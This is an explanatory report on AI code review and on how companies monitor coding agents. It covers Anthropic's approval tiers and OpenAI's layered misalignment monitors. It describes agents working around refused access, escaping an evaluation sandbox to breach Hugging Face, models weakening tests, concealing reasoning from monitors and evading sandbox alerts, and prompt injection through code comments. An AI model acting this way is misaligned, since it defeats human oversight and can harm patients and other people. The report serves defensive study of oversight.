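Microsoft said the failure was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" (ETV Bharat, *Microsoft Declares Code Red After Nearly 24-Hour Outage Hit Users Worldwide*, 2026). Woodruff concludes in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026) that people had written, reviewed and tested the failed software in the traditional way. That is plausible, but Microsoft's statement rules out AI only as the cause and doesn't identify who reviewed the fix.

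The other failure was at the FAA, which stopped departures across the United States for almost five hours on November 13. In an update two days later, the agency said that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had overwhelmed older network equipment. The network became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centers, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*.

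The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, later told Congress, "We had a bad installation." A technician for the contractor L3Harris had trouble configuring a router in Arkansas but continued installing it, unaware that the main fiber-optic line had a defect. Bedford said the incident also exposed a previously undetected weakness in the network's design, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. The day after the failure, Bedford had said there was no evidence of an AI-related problem (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*).

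The FAA case is weak evidence about code review because the immediate cause was an installation, but it shows how a hidden weakness can survive many successful changes. When the router failed, L3Harris already had 68 others of the same model running, according to WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026).

Microsoft's defect is closer to what a code reviewer might catch, but it depended on hardware and traffic that the reviewer may not have seen. Sashiko, the Linux kernel's AI reviewer, was weak on locking faults, so a model might well have missed this one too.

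## The Claude Code team's approval tiers

Human review thinned out at the customer-support company because people couldn't keep up with the code, but the Anthropic team that develops the coding agent Claude Code reduced it on purpose. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, and the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) adds the condition that reverts and incidents must not rise, because then the team would only have moved people's time from reviews to repairs.

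### From the first test to the rollback

Before there is a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that looks for common mistakes and poor style). A second agent then reviews the diff in a fresh context.

Once the pull request is open, required automated checks test the code on each platform, and any failure blocks the merge. Several model reviewers look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. A finding becomes a comment only if enough of the voting agents agree, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the team's post. Each comment blocks the merge until the author fixes the problem or closes the discussion with a reason. This is stricter than the default in Anthropic's public product, where findings don't block merges. A separate security review can also block the merge.

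A classifier, here a model that reads the change and rates its risk, then decides how many people must approve it:

| Risk | Typical changes | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the auto-updater and system prompts | One |
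| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A flag is a setting that turns a feature on or off without a new release. A second classifier can trigger human review even where the tier doesn't require it.

Some files need a person's approval whatever the classifiers decide, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. These files include billing, the auto-updater and the files that configure the automated checks, according to the blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude* by paddo (2026), a software developer. A bad change to the check files could weaken every later check, and a broken updater might be unable to deliver the update that would fix it.

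Approved changes enter a merge queue, which reruns the checks on the latest shared code with the change applied. This catches pairs of changes that work separately but fail together. For example, one pull request might rename the setting that starts an agent monitor while another adds a file that uses the old name. Each could pass the checks alone, but the queue would catch the conflict if a test checked that the monitor starts.

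New behavior usually goes to Anthropic's employees first, behind a flag. It then goes to users on the "latest" release channel and later to those on "stable". The engineer who wrote the change and an on-call engineer watch for trouble, and they can turn off the flag or revert the change. The team expects every layer to miss some problems and relies on fast rollback for those that get through them all.

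### Fifty rounds in one night

The team tests its model reviewer every day on past pull requests that caused incidents or needed reverting. Engineers who know the code have confirmed each bug and its location. Whenever the team changes the reviewer's instructions, tools or model, it uses this set to measure the effect.

In one case, the reviewer and the author went through more than 50 rounds of review and fixes overnight. About 59% of the places the reviewer kept flagging were in code that had been there since the first review, so later rounds were mostly finding old bugs that earlier rounds had missed.

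Under the team's revised rules for repeat reviews, the reviewer stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. @IT reports that the share of internal pull requests that passed within one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the share needing five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. The team tracks recall alongside the number of rounds, so it should notice if the shorter process misses many more of the bugs in its test set.

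That is a sensible compromise for a desktop tool. A pump company should instead conclude from the episode that one review can leave many of a change's defects unreported. For dose-limit code, the company could keep running fresh reviews until several in a row find nothing, and send the change to an engineer if that never happens.

### Why the revert rate can't identify the layer responsible

From June to September 2026, while the team was removing human approvals, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This suggests that quality doesn't have to collapse when people read less code.

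But it doesn't show that any particular layer worked. The mix of changes could have produced the same result, as in this invented example:

| | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Routine changes | 500, with 2 reverts | 1,500, with 6 reverts |
| Risky changes | 500, with 18 reverts | 500, with 18 reverts |
| Total | 1,000, with 20 reverts (2%) | 2,000, with 24 reverts (1.2%) |

The revert rate falls by 40%, even though routine and risky changes are each as likely to fail as before and the number of reverts rises from 20 to 24.

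The team was also adjusting its reviewer over these months, and the models that write the code may have improved. Greater use of flags could also lower the revert rate, because engineers may turn off a faulty feature and fix it later instead of reverting it. A before-and-after comparison combines all these effects.

To separate the layers' effects, the team could skip one layer for a random sample of low-risk changes, or record which layer first caught each defect. For the model reviewer alone, *The 80% Threshold* (2026) reports that Anthropic looked back at past production incidents and found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. If that is still roughly right, the other layers matter a great deal.

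The team also has no "circuit breaker" that would automatically require more human approvals when reverts or incidents rise. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) pointed out this gap. The team's engineers want a circuit breaker before they let more changes merge without a person, but it would respond only after some faulty changes had reached users.

### The case for ending human inspection

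*The End of Code Review*, a June 2026 paper by Martin Monperrus of Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues that most code changes need no human reviewer. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and changes often wait more than a day for it. Agents can look for defects, enforce style and explain the code to colleagues at lower cost. As agents improve, they miss fewer defects that a person would catch, but the person's time costs as much as before.

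Monperrus thinks that having people approve code written by agents is a dead end. Agents produce more than people can read, so the approvals become rubber stamps that slow the company down and add little assurance. This is his strongest point, and the silent approvals at the customer-support company fit it well.

Monperrus's evidence that agents can take over is weaker. He relies heavily on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. The share that agents solved rose from under 2% to more than 70% in about two years. But those agents were given a description of the problem, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported. In the tests of known defects, the best models found only about a third of the defects. Monperrus also calls agent reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but Anthropic's take many minutes, and models' findings vary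 between runs.

Review also spreads knowledge of the code, and Monperrus and the Claude Code team give similar answers on this point. Nobody on the team understands all of Claude Code, and the team thinks nobody needs to, because Claude can explain any part within minutes. Relying on such explanations is risky for a dose limit, because if Claude misunderstood the requirement when it wrote the code, it may repeat the misunderstanding when it explains the code.

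Despite its title, the paper still requires human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where a named person must be legally responsible. Pump and flight software would usually qualify. The harder cases are changes that look routine but affect a safety function.

### Requiring several models to agree

Monperrus's main safeguard against a model silently approving a faulty change is to require several agents to agree. He also wants reviewers trained to answer "I don't know" when they are unsure.

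The Claude Code team uses voting to reduce false alarms, by requiring its agents to agree before a *finding* counts. Monperrus instead requires agreement before an *approval* counts, which reduces missed defects. In the earlier example, three independent reviewers each find a third of the defects. Together they catch about 70% if one objection is enough to block a change. If two of them have to report the same defect, they catch about 26%, fewer than one reviewer would alone. The Claude Code vote is less severe than that because the voting agents see the finding and only have to judge it, but they can still reject a correct one.

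Requiring unanimous approval can also block sound changes. If three models each wrongly rejected a quarter of sound changes, as the better models did in Jin and Chen's study, and their errors were independent, at least one would object to 58% of sound changes. A pump company could tolerate that in a few folders, but probably not across its whole codebase.

The benefit depends on the models missing different defects, and the evidence on this is mixed. Understanding Data's *AI Code Review* reports that, in a comparison of four AI reviewers, 93.4% of the 617 flagged places were flagged by only one reviewer. This suggests that the reviewers notice different things, but the figure may overstate the difference because it includes false alarms, which two reviewers are unlikely to share.

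paddo objects that every reviewer in the Claude Code process is Claude, so any number of votes can share one blind spot. In 51 cases from paddo's own projects, a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude had reviewed it. In 29 of them it found at least one serious bug, such as a refund that the system counted twice after a timeout. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

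These figures are rough, as paddo says. Claude had reviewed at medium effort, one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 cases, and some of the bugs were introduced after Claude's review. The figures also don't include a comparison with a second review by Claude, which the 50-round episode suggests might have found some of the same bugs. On one coding task in paddo's separate tests, no model from any company passed.

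Even so, a second company's model looks like a cheap and worthwhile addition, but it is a poor substitute for a human reviewer on safety-critical code until someone measures how often the models miss the same defect. For example, three models might all approve the faster screen if nobody has documented that the dose warning must appear before delivery starts.

Monperrus separately addresses the objection that the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it can share blind spots. He recommends specialised security models for this problem, but these, like Codex Security, might ignore a lost dose warning.

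### Layers that need a way back

The Claude Code team can accept some missed defects because it can undo most of them quickly and easily. A developer whose coding tool breaks in the morning may lose some work and have a repaired version by the afternoon. But a flight computer may be in the air when a fault appears, and an implanted device may have no safe moment to restart, so the harm can be done before anyone starts a rollback.

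Gradual release is also less useful when failures injure people. Suppose the pump company first sends an update to 100 pumps that each deliver ten infusions a day, and a defect affects one infusion in 10,000. After a week and 7,000 infusions, there is about a 50% chance that the defect has not appeared. If it does appear, it will be during a patient's infusion. Releasing in stages still limits how many patients are exposed, but the company would have to do its early trials on pumps that aren't connected to anyone.

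The layers before the merge (tests, required checks, model and security reviews, human approval and the merge queue) don't depend on being able to reverse a change, and they work the same way for a pump's code as for a web page's. They have to catch more in the pump's code, though, because no later layer can easily repair what they miss.

Better tests are probably the best place to start. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three kinds, and all of them would suit the dose-entry screen:

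- An end-to-end test goes through the whole task as a nurse would, from entering a dose to starting delivery.
- A property test states something that must always hold, such as "delivery never starts above the soft limit without a warning", and generates thousands of inputs that might break it.
- A differential test runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and reports any difference in behavior.

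The differential test is especially useful because it could reveal the lost warning even if nobody had anticipated that failure. It would still need to include a case in which a nurse enters an excessive dose and immediately presses "start".

Tests can mislead when a model changes them along with the code. In April, while Anthropic was using Claude to rewrite the core of its API, about 98% of the tests passed. But when engineers replayed real traffic, only about a quarter of the compared entries matched the old version, according to menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API*. The engineers also found more than a hundred weakened checks in tests carried over from the old code. A pump company should therefore require a person to approve any change to a safety test.

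### The classifier as a safety-critical component

In the Claude Code process, the classifier determines whether a person will look for bugs in a change, but it doesn't find bugs itself. If it wrongly rates a change to a web page as low risk, the team may have to revert the change, but the same error on a change to a dose limit removes a safeguard that could have prevented an injury. When the classifier is used on code like this, it also meets the definition used for safety-critical code.

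The classifier's mistakes can also be hard to see. Suppose 20 of a pump company's 1,000 changes affect a safety function, and the classifier sends 19 of them to a person. If it correctly rates the other 980 as low risk, its accuracy is 99.9%. The one mistake is among 981 changes that nobody reads, and a random audit of 50 of them would have about a 5% chance of including it.

A classifier could easily misjudge the changes in both running examples. One makes a screen faster, and the other renames a setting. A list of files that always need human review would help with the first if it included the dose-entry screen. It might not help with the second, because the fault is in a file that the pull request doesn't change, and the rename could look like a harmless change to a flag.

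Meta bases its risk score on outcomes, using a model that predicts how likely each change is to cause a production incident. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) reports that when Meta loosened the threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile of risk, the share of changes handled automatically rose to 60.31% and its safety measures stayed within their limits. Tuning a threshold this way requires data from many past incidents. A pump company has had few incidents, and the most serious kind may never have happened.

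Anthropic also uses risk ratings earlier in development, when teams may approve their own project's security review if Claude rates the launch as low enough risk. The company allowed this only after it had gained confidence in Claude's ratings. To gain similar confidence about safety-critical code, a company would have to test the classifier on changes that look harmless but are known to be dangerous. By the earlier rule of thumb, the classifier would have to catch about 300 such changes without missing any to show a miss rate below 1%.

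Monperrus warns that someone could manipulate a model reviewer by hiding instructions in a code comment, and says no defence fully solves the problem. The same method could make a classifier label a dangerous change as routine.

The safest use of a classifier on such code is to let it add human approvals but never remove them. The company would set a minimum number of approvals for each folder, so a wrong rating could at worst leave a change with only that minimum. If the classifier crashed or gave no answer, a person would review the change.

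### Claude Ship

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released much of this process as a product, still partly in beta. *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes three agents: Code Review reports defects, PR Steward fixes failed checks and responds to comments, and Claude Approvals applies a policy that the customer writes. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* had described approval as a human decision. Claude can now approve a change if the customer's policy allows it.

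The policy is a file in the repository. For each folder, it can set how many people must approve a change and whether Claude may approve or only comment. If a change matches several rules, the strictest one applies. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that a rule can also use a classifier's output or simple facts, such as how many lines changed.

PR Steward is designed not to approve or merge anything, and after each edit it posts a comment explaining how to undo the change. A related command, /ship, opens a pull request from a developer's own session and works on it for up to seven days. It will not commit the developer's pending edits to files that set rules for the agents or the automated checks, so the developer has to commit those herself, according to Osmani's *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe-only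 mode, which shows what the system would decide without enforcing it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026).

The product still leaves several ways for a change to merge without independent human review:

- The approval check blocks a merge only if the customer makes it a required check in GitHub.
- The author can count as one of the required people, so a rule asking for one person may involve no second reader.
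- Where GitHub requires one approval, Claude's can be that approval.
- A rule that lets Claude approve does not start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

Anthropic documents all of these and explains how to avoid them, but a team could easily overlook the last one. For its dose-limit folder, the pump company would want a rule that limits Claude to commenting and requires approval from two people other than the author. It would also have to make the approval check mandatory in GitHub and keep its tests as a separate required check, because the policy can't read their results.

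## OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

Tests and approval rules show little about how an agent behaved while it worked. OpenAI has a separate system for catching misconduct by the agents its own staff use, which it described publicly in March and October 2026. Between those dates, unmonitored agents broke into another company's systems.

### The March system

By March, OpenAI had monitored its internal coding agents for five months, as Tarre reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). These agents can reach some company systems, read the code behind the company's safeguards and, in some cases, try to change it. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, reviewed the full record, including the user's messages, the agent's chain of thought, the commands it ran and their results. The monitor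 gave suspicious sessions a category and a severity, and passed them to people.

The monitor covered all but 0.1% of the traffic and processed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert, many because OpenAI's testers had deliberately provoked the agent. No real session reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as a coherent hidden plan.

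If the total was 30 million sessions, the monitor raised an alert in one of every 30,000, or about seven a day. A small team could investigate each one properly. But the 0.1% of sessions that went unmonitored would number 30,000. Most of them came from custom or local setups, so they may have differed from the monitored sessions.

In one case, an agent that was refused access to something tried several ways around the restriction before it complied. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which reduced such incidents but didn't eliminate them. A model reviewer could behave the same way if a permission error stopped it from running a test.

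OpenAI said it could not yet measure with confidence how much the monitor missed in real traffic. The monitor did flag every session that employees reported separately, and it got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes. But employees can report only what they notice, and OpenAI said the sabotage test was easier than real use in several respects.

Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions wouldn't easily fill this gap. Suppose one session in 100,000 contained serious misconduct that the monitor missed. The 30 million sessions would include 300 of these, but people would have to read about 300,000 unflagged sessions to have a 95% chance of finding one. Planting misconduct and counting how often the monitor catches it takes much less work, but the result depends on how realistic the planted cases are.

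The monitor was also looking for misconduct, so it would have had nothing to flag if a model reviewer had missed the lost dose warning through an honest mistake.

### July 2026: evaluations without a monitor

The March figures were for coding agents in everyday use. In July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents used a research model that OpenAI had built only for internal use. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for its platform. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

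OpenAI's misalignment monitors, which check for behavior the company doesn't intend, were not active during these evaluations. The company relied on the isolation of the test environment, so when that isolation failed, no monitor reported it.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, an OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were communicating with one another and decided not to intervene or tell anyone more senior. By his account, OpenAI did not deal with the problem until after an attack on its own systems on July 19.

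OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring it had deployed by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes this estimate and argues that the incident supports monitoring, because the monitors weren't running and so hadn't failed. That seems right, although it doesn't show whether they would have worked.

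The incident also shows that a company reporting a coverage figure needs to state what it is a percentage of. OpenAI could truthfully report that it monitored more than 99.9% of its coding traffic while a different kind of work, with a more dangerous purpose, ran unmonitored. A pump company could make the same mistake by monitoring the model that reviews its product code and forgetting the one that reviews the code for its test equipment.

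According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI responded by tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. It also stopped training its Astra model for two weeks.

Monitoring became compulsory for all use of Astra, and for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools when the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* puts the extra computing at about 20% of what the monitored work uses, though this varies a lot. If the same proportion held for one of Anthropic's $15 to $25 code reviews, monitoring would add $3 to $5, which is a trivial expense for dose-limit code.

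### The October system, layer by layer

In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a much larger system. It starts with cheap checks on a lot of activity and spends more computing on the cases that look suspicious. Internal coding traffic, which comes from OpenAI's own use of its Codex agent, takes a slightly different route from other work:

| Layer | What it does | Internal coding traffic |
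|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity | Skips this layer |
| 1. Monitoring model | Reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Runs at the end of each turn, and whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work |
| 2. Investigating agent | Reads the agent's wider history and can run code | Runs when layer 1 flags something |
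| 3. Automated investigation | Compares the agent's record with network logs and other system records | Follows layer 2, before any alert to a person |
| Human response | Examines the evidence and contains the incident | Automatic paging is switched off |

As a model works, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. An **activation probe** is a small program trained to recognize patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany bad behavior. Probes take little compute, so OpenAI can run them on a great deal of activity. It sets them to catch as much bad behavior as possible, which causes more false alarms.

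OpenAI is still studying whether the probes can detect kinds of misbehavior it hasn't seen before, so it also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. This sample is much more likely to reveal repeated misbehavior than a single disastrous act. If the probes miss one bad session, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If they miss 20 similar sessions, the chance of including at least one is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

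It also gives a rough estimate of how much the probes miss. OpenAI had no such estimate for its monitor in March. Three bad sessions in the sample would suggest about 60 in all the unflagged traffic, plus any that the next layer failed to recognize.

All internal coding traffic goes straight to the monitoring model, so it doesn't need this sample. NDTV Profit attributes this direct route to the sensitivity of the probes. Traffic from frontier reinforcement learning, the training of OpenAI's most capable models, also goes straight to the monitoring model.

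**The monitoring model** is the layer closest to the March system, but it no longer runs only after the whole session ends. In a three-hour session, a check at the end of an early turn (the work an agent does between one instruction and its reply) could reveal a problem hours sooner than one at the end of the session. OpenAI is also moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes for coding traffic and frontier training, which would cap the delay.

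OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on its sibling models, Terra and Luna, though it says part of the advantage came from instructions it had tuned for Sol. It published no detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much even the best monitor misses.

**The investigating agent.** The monitoring model gets roughly the same information the agent had when it acted, but a flagged action can look different with more context. For example, an attempt to break into a server is alarming in ordinary work but expected in a security exercise. The investigating agent can look up the purpose of an evaluation, read the rest of the agent's history and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. OpenAI has a security investigator that looks for incidents that may need someone to step in, and an alignment investigator that looks for behavior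 researchers should study.

Layer 3, which uses records from outside the conversation, is probably the most useful idea for monitoring a model reviewer. Even a complete transcript depends partly on what the agent chose to write, while other systems produce the network logs and system records. A reviewer may argue persuasively that the dose-limit tests passed, but the test server's log will show whether they ran. A company can check the reviewer's claim against the log with an ordinary program, without trusting a second model's judgement.

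All this monitoring runs alongside the work, so agents and training runs don't wait for it. When a monitor flags a model during training, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged, because a penalty could teach the model to hide misconduct in its reasoning. OpenAI considers the flags when it later decides whether to continue or change a training run, according to its *How we measure alignment*.

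### From an alert to a person

Where OpenAI has turned on paging, which alerts the person on duty directly, high-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Some critical alerts also pause the agent's work automatically.

Because of false alarms, OpenAI pages people at all hours only for alerts from frontier training. Alerts from most other traffic page people only during working hours, and alerts from internal coding traffic don't page anyone. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes to copy the system for a code reviewer, because internal coding is the work most like code review.

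The volume of sessions makes the decision easier to understand. Thirty million sessions in five months is about 200,000 a day. If one session in 10,000 produced a false alarm, the person on duty would get 20 false pages a day. If a real emergency came once a month, there would be about 600 false pages for every real one, and most people would stop reacting quickly long before the real one came.

If alerts don't page anyone, people may respond slowly even when the monitor is fast. Suppose an agent makes a change at 6 p.m. on a Friday that stops a monitor from starting. Layer 1 might flag it within half an hour, but if nobody looks at the alerts until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours will have passed since the change.

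OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's work if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This seems the right default for safety-critical code, because it would stop the agent even when nobody is awake to see the alert. If the alert were false, the company would lose some of the agent's time.

A pump company could go further and, for its few most dangerous folders, hold each merge until the monitor had finished checking the session in which the model reviewed the change. Monitoring would still happen after the merge everywhere else. Waiting half an hour would be a nuisance for a web page that changes 20 times a day, but hardly for pump software.

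The company couldn't leave the response to OpenAI, because the version of the monitoring system for outside customers doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. It can pause a conversation where the product supports that, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. The system covers only certain models and kinds of request, so the company would have to check that it covers the reviewer. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells customers that the monitor can miss problems and that they should keep human approval for consequential actions, which surely include merging a change to dose-limit code.

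### A replay and a live catch

OpenAI has two main pieces of evidence that the new system works. One comes from running the October monitors on activity recorded in July. In that test, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the test environment, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

The other case happened during a training run in September, when a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The team could investigate while the run was still going, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened the isolation.

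The September catch is better evidence than the replay, although the replay's margin is more impressive. OpenAI already knew what the July agents had done when it ran the replay. It uses recorded incidents to test its monitors, so its engineers may have adjusted the system with this case or similar ones in mind. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the replay's result.

The July agents were also working without a monitor, so recordings of their work can't show how they might have acted or reasoned differently if they had expected one. OpenAI says its advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals.

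A replay also can't test how people would respond to an alert. In May, a team saw something odd and let it continue, and people might have done the same after an early alert in July. The July incident began in evaluations, where alerts under the October rules would page people only during working hours. An alert on a Friday evening could wait more than 60 hours, twice the margin in the replay, unless the system paused the agents automatically.

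In September, by contrast, the monitors detected an escape in live activity without having been given a description of it, and a real person responded. But this was a single success, and a monitor that catches only half of all escapes would have had an even chance of catching it. The escape also happened during frontier training, the only kind of work for which OpenAI pages people around the clock. If the same monitors had flagged a coding agent, people would have responded more slowly.

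Even when monitoring works, it detects an action after it has happened. The model was already on the internet when the alert went out, and the 18 minutes mattered little because it apparently did no serious damage in that time. The same 18 minutes could matter much more for a change that takes effect immediately, such as the renamed monitor setting.

OpenAI also tests the system with simulated attacks and audits of current traffic. Those tests could eventually be more informative than either case, because they can include many kinds of misconduct and produce a miss rate. It would help if OpenAI published the results.

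### Protecting the code that runs the monitor

Both outside testers and OpenAI itself have found gaps in this monitoring (for the outside tests, see Rein and Kaufman, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). Any company that lets agents work on its code should expect gaps, because a monitor is also software. An agent that can edit the company's code may be able to edit the part that runs the monitor, and it could damage that part by mistake as easily as on purpose. Changes to the code that configures monitoring therefore need a person's approval, and the agents must not be able to remove that requirement.

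OpenAI has added or planned several protections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026). It monitors Codex through the service that handles requests to the model, outside the agent's direct control. Auto-Review, an automated reviewer that OpenAI requires for all internal Codex use, now detects and blocks attempts to disable the monitoring. OpenAI also plans to require each type of work to have a safety case that sets out the monitoring needed, and to stop any work that lacks a valid case or doesn't meet its terms.

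Running the monitor outside the agent's control is probably the strongest of these measures, because it doesn't depend on anyone spotting a bad change. The planned safety cases would also help with the problem behind the July incident, because work that nobody had thought to monitor would stop. Auto-Review is useful, but it can make mistakes, like the automated reviewers that the monitoring system is meant to check. For this code, it should be used only in addition to human approval.

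In a fairly simple arrangement, the company could list the files that start the monitor, contain its instructions and set where its alerts go, together with the tests that check all this and the list itself. Any change to a listed file would need approval from someone who is responsible for monitoring and didn't ask for the change. An agent's approval wouldn't count, and the rule would apply however a risk classifier rated the change.

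Human review works badly when people have too much to read, but few changes should touch monitoring code. If 10 of a company's 5,000 weekly changes do, two people could each spend an hour on every one, which would take 20 hours a week in total. The senior engineer in the earlier example had 12 minutes for each change.

A list of files could still miss the renamed setting. The company could catch that by starting an agent under the monitor every day, having it do something harmless but forbidden, and checking that an alert arrives. If none does, the monitor is broken, whatever the cause. The default should also change so that a program refuses to start any agents if it finds no value for the setting.

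### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

This system is hard to compare with those of OpenAI's main rivals, because neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published the same three statistics for its own coding agents: the share of sessions covered, the delay before review and the number of alerts.

Anthropic has publicly discussed the Claude Code team's review process and revert rate, but revert rates track changes to code and don't show how often an agent exceeded its permissions or misreported its work. Google DeepMind researchers contributed to the 2025 statement on chain-of-thought monitoring, which advises the field but doesn't describe how Google monitors its own agents.

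Anthropic or Google could have a better monitoring system than OpenAI and say little about it. OpenAI's record may look worse than theirs partly because more of it is public, and criticizing a company for each disclosure gives it a reason to make fewer.

OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, argues that developers should have to monitor for misaligned behavior and demonstrate that their safeguards work. Lehane also wants developers to notify an organization promptly in writing if a model gets past the organization's security and reaches its protected systems or confidential information. The proposal is sensible, although such a rule would cost OpenAI, which has already paid for a monitoring system, less than it would cost a competitor that had to build one.

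According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a framework from September lets any OpenAI employee flag misaligned behavior for investigation and ask the company to publish it, but technical staff decide whether to publish. OpenAI cautions that the individual reports don't indicate how often such behavior occurs.

A more useful disclosure would give the coverage for each type of work, the longest possible delay, the hours when an alert reaches a person, and the detection rate, meaning the share of planted misconduct that the monitor catches. OpenAI has published much of the first three. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. OpenAI still has not published the detection rate, which a company would need most when deciding how far to trust such a monitor.

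Outside assessors may provide some scrutiny of OpenAI's monitoring. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that can include access to its monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

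Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models have tried to undermine safeguards during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any cuts limit what readers can judge for themselves.

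## Official measurements of how well models can be monitored

Apollo's assessors will examine whether OpenAI's models reveal misconduct in their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been measuring similar things in several companies' models before release. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, assessed how oversight of AI was likely to change, drawing partly on 25 expert interviews. AISI warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without effective intervention. By December, Taylor and colleagues had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

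### Four properties and how AISI tested them

A model is easiest to monitor if it has to write out its reasoning to do hard work and has little control over what that text reveals. It also helps if misconduct shows in the model's actions, and if the model behaves the same whether or not it expects someone to be watching. ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December findings, gives results that bear on each property:

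| Property | What AISI measured | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs written reasoning | Hardest math problems solved without written working, by the time a strong competition student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Has little control over its reasoning text | Ability to leave out specified content when told to | Lower | Higher, but hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words |
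| Shows misconduct in its actions | Share of attempted escapes from a simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alert | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |
| Behaves the same when watched | Share of runs in which the model considered that it might be in an evaluation | No figure given | 96% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

The minutes in the first row estimate how hard the problems are. The problems are mathematical, so the estimates don't translate directly to code, but a sevenfold increase is large. OpenAI's own tests also suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes the company's statement that Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Google has said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning remains legible.

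In the second test, AISI told the models what to omit, so the result shows that models can control their reasoning text, but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

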